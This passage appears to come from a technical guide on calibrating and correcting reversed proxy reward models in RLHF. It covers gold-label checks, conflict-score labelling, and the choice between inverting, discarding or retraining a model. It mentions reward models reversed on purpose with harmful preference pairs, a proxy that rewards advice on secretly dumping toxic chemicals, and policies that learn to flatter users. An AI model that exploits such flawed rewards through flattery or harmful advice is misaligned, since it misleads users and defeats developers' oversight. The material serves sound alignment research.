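As the weight becomes more negative, the policy's common answers change, and the old calibration set soon represents them poorly. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, n answers from the reference policy provide only about as much information as n·exp(−β²) answers from the policy tilted by weight β. For 400 answers, that is about 147 at a weight of −1 and 7 at a weight of −2.

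Collecting new gold rewards on the tilted policy's own answers gives a direct check on the weight. By the covariance identity, a slightly more negative weight would still help if the proxy and gold rewards have negative covariance on these answers. If the covariance is positive, the weight may already be too negative.

Ziegler and colleagues dealt with a similar shift in ordinary RLHF by collecting human preference labels during training and retraining the reward model 19 times. In summarization with 60,000 labels, people preferred the resulting policy's summaries on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles over those of a policy trained only on labels for the original model's answers. For the simpler task of continuing text in a given style, collecting labels during training made little difference.

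Constant relabelling made the software harder to debug and the labels harder to check, so the researchers recommend working in batches. Developers would label some answers, train the policy with the reward model frozen, then label answers from the new policy. The same schedule suits a negative weight, because developers can use each batch to check the sign before optimisation continues.

A change in the prompts or the reference policy requires new gold rewards. A proxy calibrated on medical questions could need a weight of the opposite sign on legal ones, and a new reference policy could make different mistakes.

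### Choosing which answers to label

Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, try to make human labels go further by collecting them where the proxy and the policy disagree. For each prompt they sample several answers, then give each answer y a conflict score:

|(r(y) − mean of r) / SD of r − (log p(y) − mean of log p) / SD of log p|.

The means and standard deviations are calculated over the sampled answers to that prompt. An answer with a proxy reward 2 standard deviations above average and a log-probability 1 standard deviation below average gets a conflict score of 3. The researchers also count how many pairs of answers the proxy and policy rank in opposite orders. People then label the high-conflict answers, and the developer uses those labels to refit the reward model before training the policy.

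A conflict can mean that the proxy has learned something useful that the policy hasn't, or that both lack the relevant knowledge. In one example, neither model had been trained on environmental harm, and the proxy gave 3.91 to advice on secretly dumping toxic chemicals. In another, neither had been trained on threats to national security, and the proxy gave −3.69 to an answer that required recruits' consent. In a third, the proxy correctly penalised a harmful answer that the policy was quite likely to give. The conflict score doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it doesn't show that the proxy should have a negative weight. A person has to decide which model is right.

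Liu, Khajavi and colleagues report that labelling a small number of high-conflict answers improved alignment on two tasks, even with a biased proxy. Their method assumes a strong starting policy and treats agreement between the policy and the proxy as low risk. It would therefore miss an error they share, such as when the policy tends to flatter users and the proxy rewards flattery. Longer answers tend to have lower total log-probabilities, so the method should be good at finding long answers with suspiciously high scores, but it may also flag good answers just because they are long.

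High-conflict answers are not a random sample, so they can't be used directly to set a single reward weight. Suppose they make up 10% of the reference policy's output but half of the labels. To recover the average covariance, each high-conflict label should count 0.2 times and each other label 1.8 times. With this correction, 400 labels estimate the average covariance about as precisely as 244 random ones would, but they give much more detail about the high-conflict answers.

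### Inverting, discarding or retraining

Since a negative weight requires gold labels, the developer must decide whether inversion is the best use of them. Its main advantage is that the developer has to estimate only one number. A few dozen labels can reveal a strong reversal, and a few hundred a moderate one. Training a new reward model usually takes more labels. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as 20,000 on the style tasks, while the summarisation runs used up to 60,000.

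Inversion keeps all the proxy's other mistakes. It cannot make the proxy favour accuracy if the scores depend only on length, and it reverses any sound preferences along with the bad ones. Retraining can correct some preferences without changing others, and it may need less data than training a new model. Puri and Prakash reversed two strong reward models with only 1,000 harmful pairs, so a similar number of correct pairs might repair some reversed models.

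The two approaches can be combined. In reward models like those of Puri and Prakash, changing the sign of the final list of weights inverts the model exactly, and training on gold labels could continue from there. If the original model was mostly backwards, training then starts much closer to the right answer. The developer should set aside some gold labels to check the result, because the model will look better than it is on the labels used to train it.

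A negative weight is most attractive when gold labels are scarce, the reversal is strong on nearly all prompts and the developer cannot change the reward model, perhaps because another company provides it. If a bug or swapped labels caused the reversal, fixing that is safer than adding a second reversal. If there are too few gold labels to tell whether the weight should be positive or negative, discarding the proxy avoids the risk of optimising in the wrong direction.

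A negative weight is also justified only for the version of the reward model that the developer tested. If the provider later fixes the reversal and the weight stays at −1.5, the policy will start favouring worse answers.
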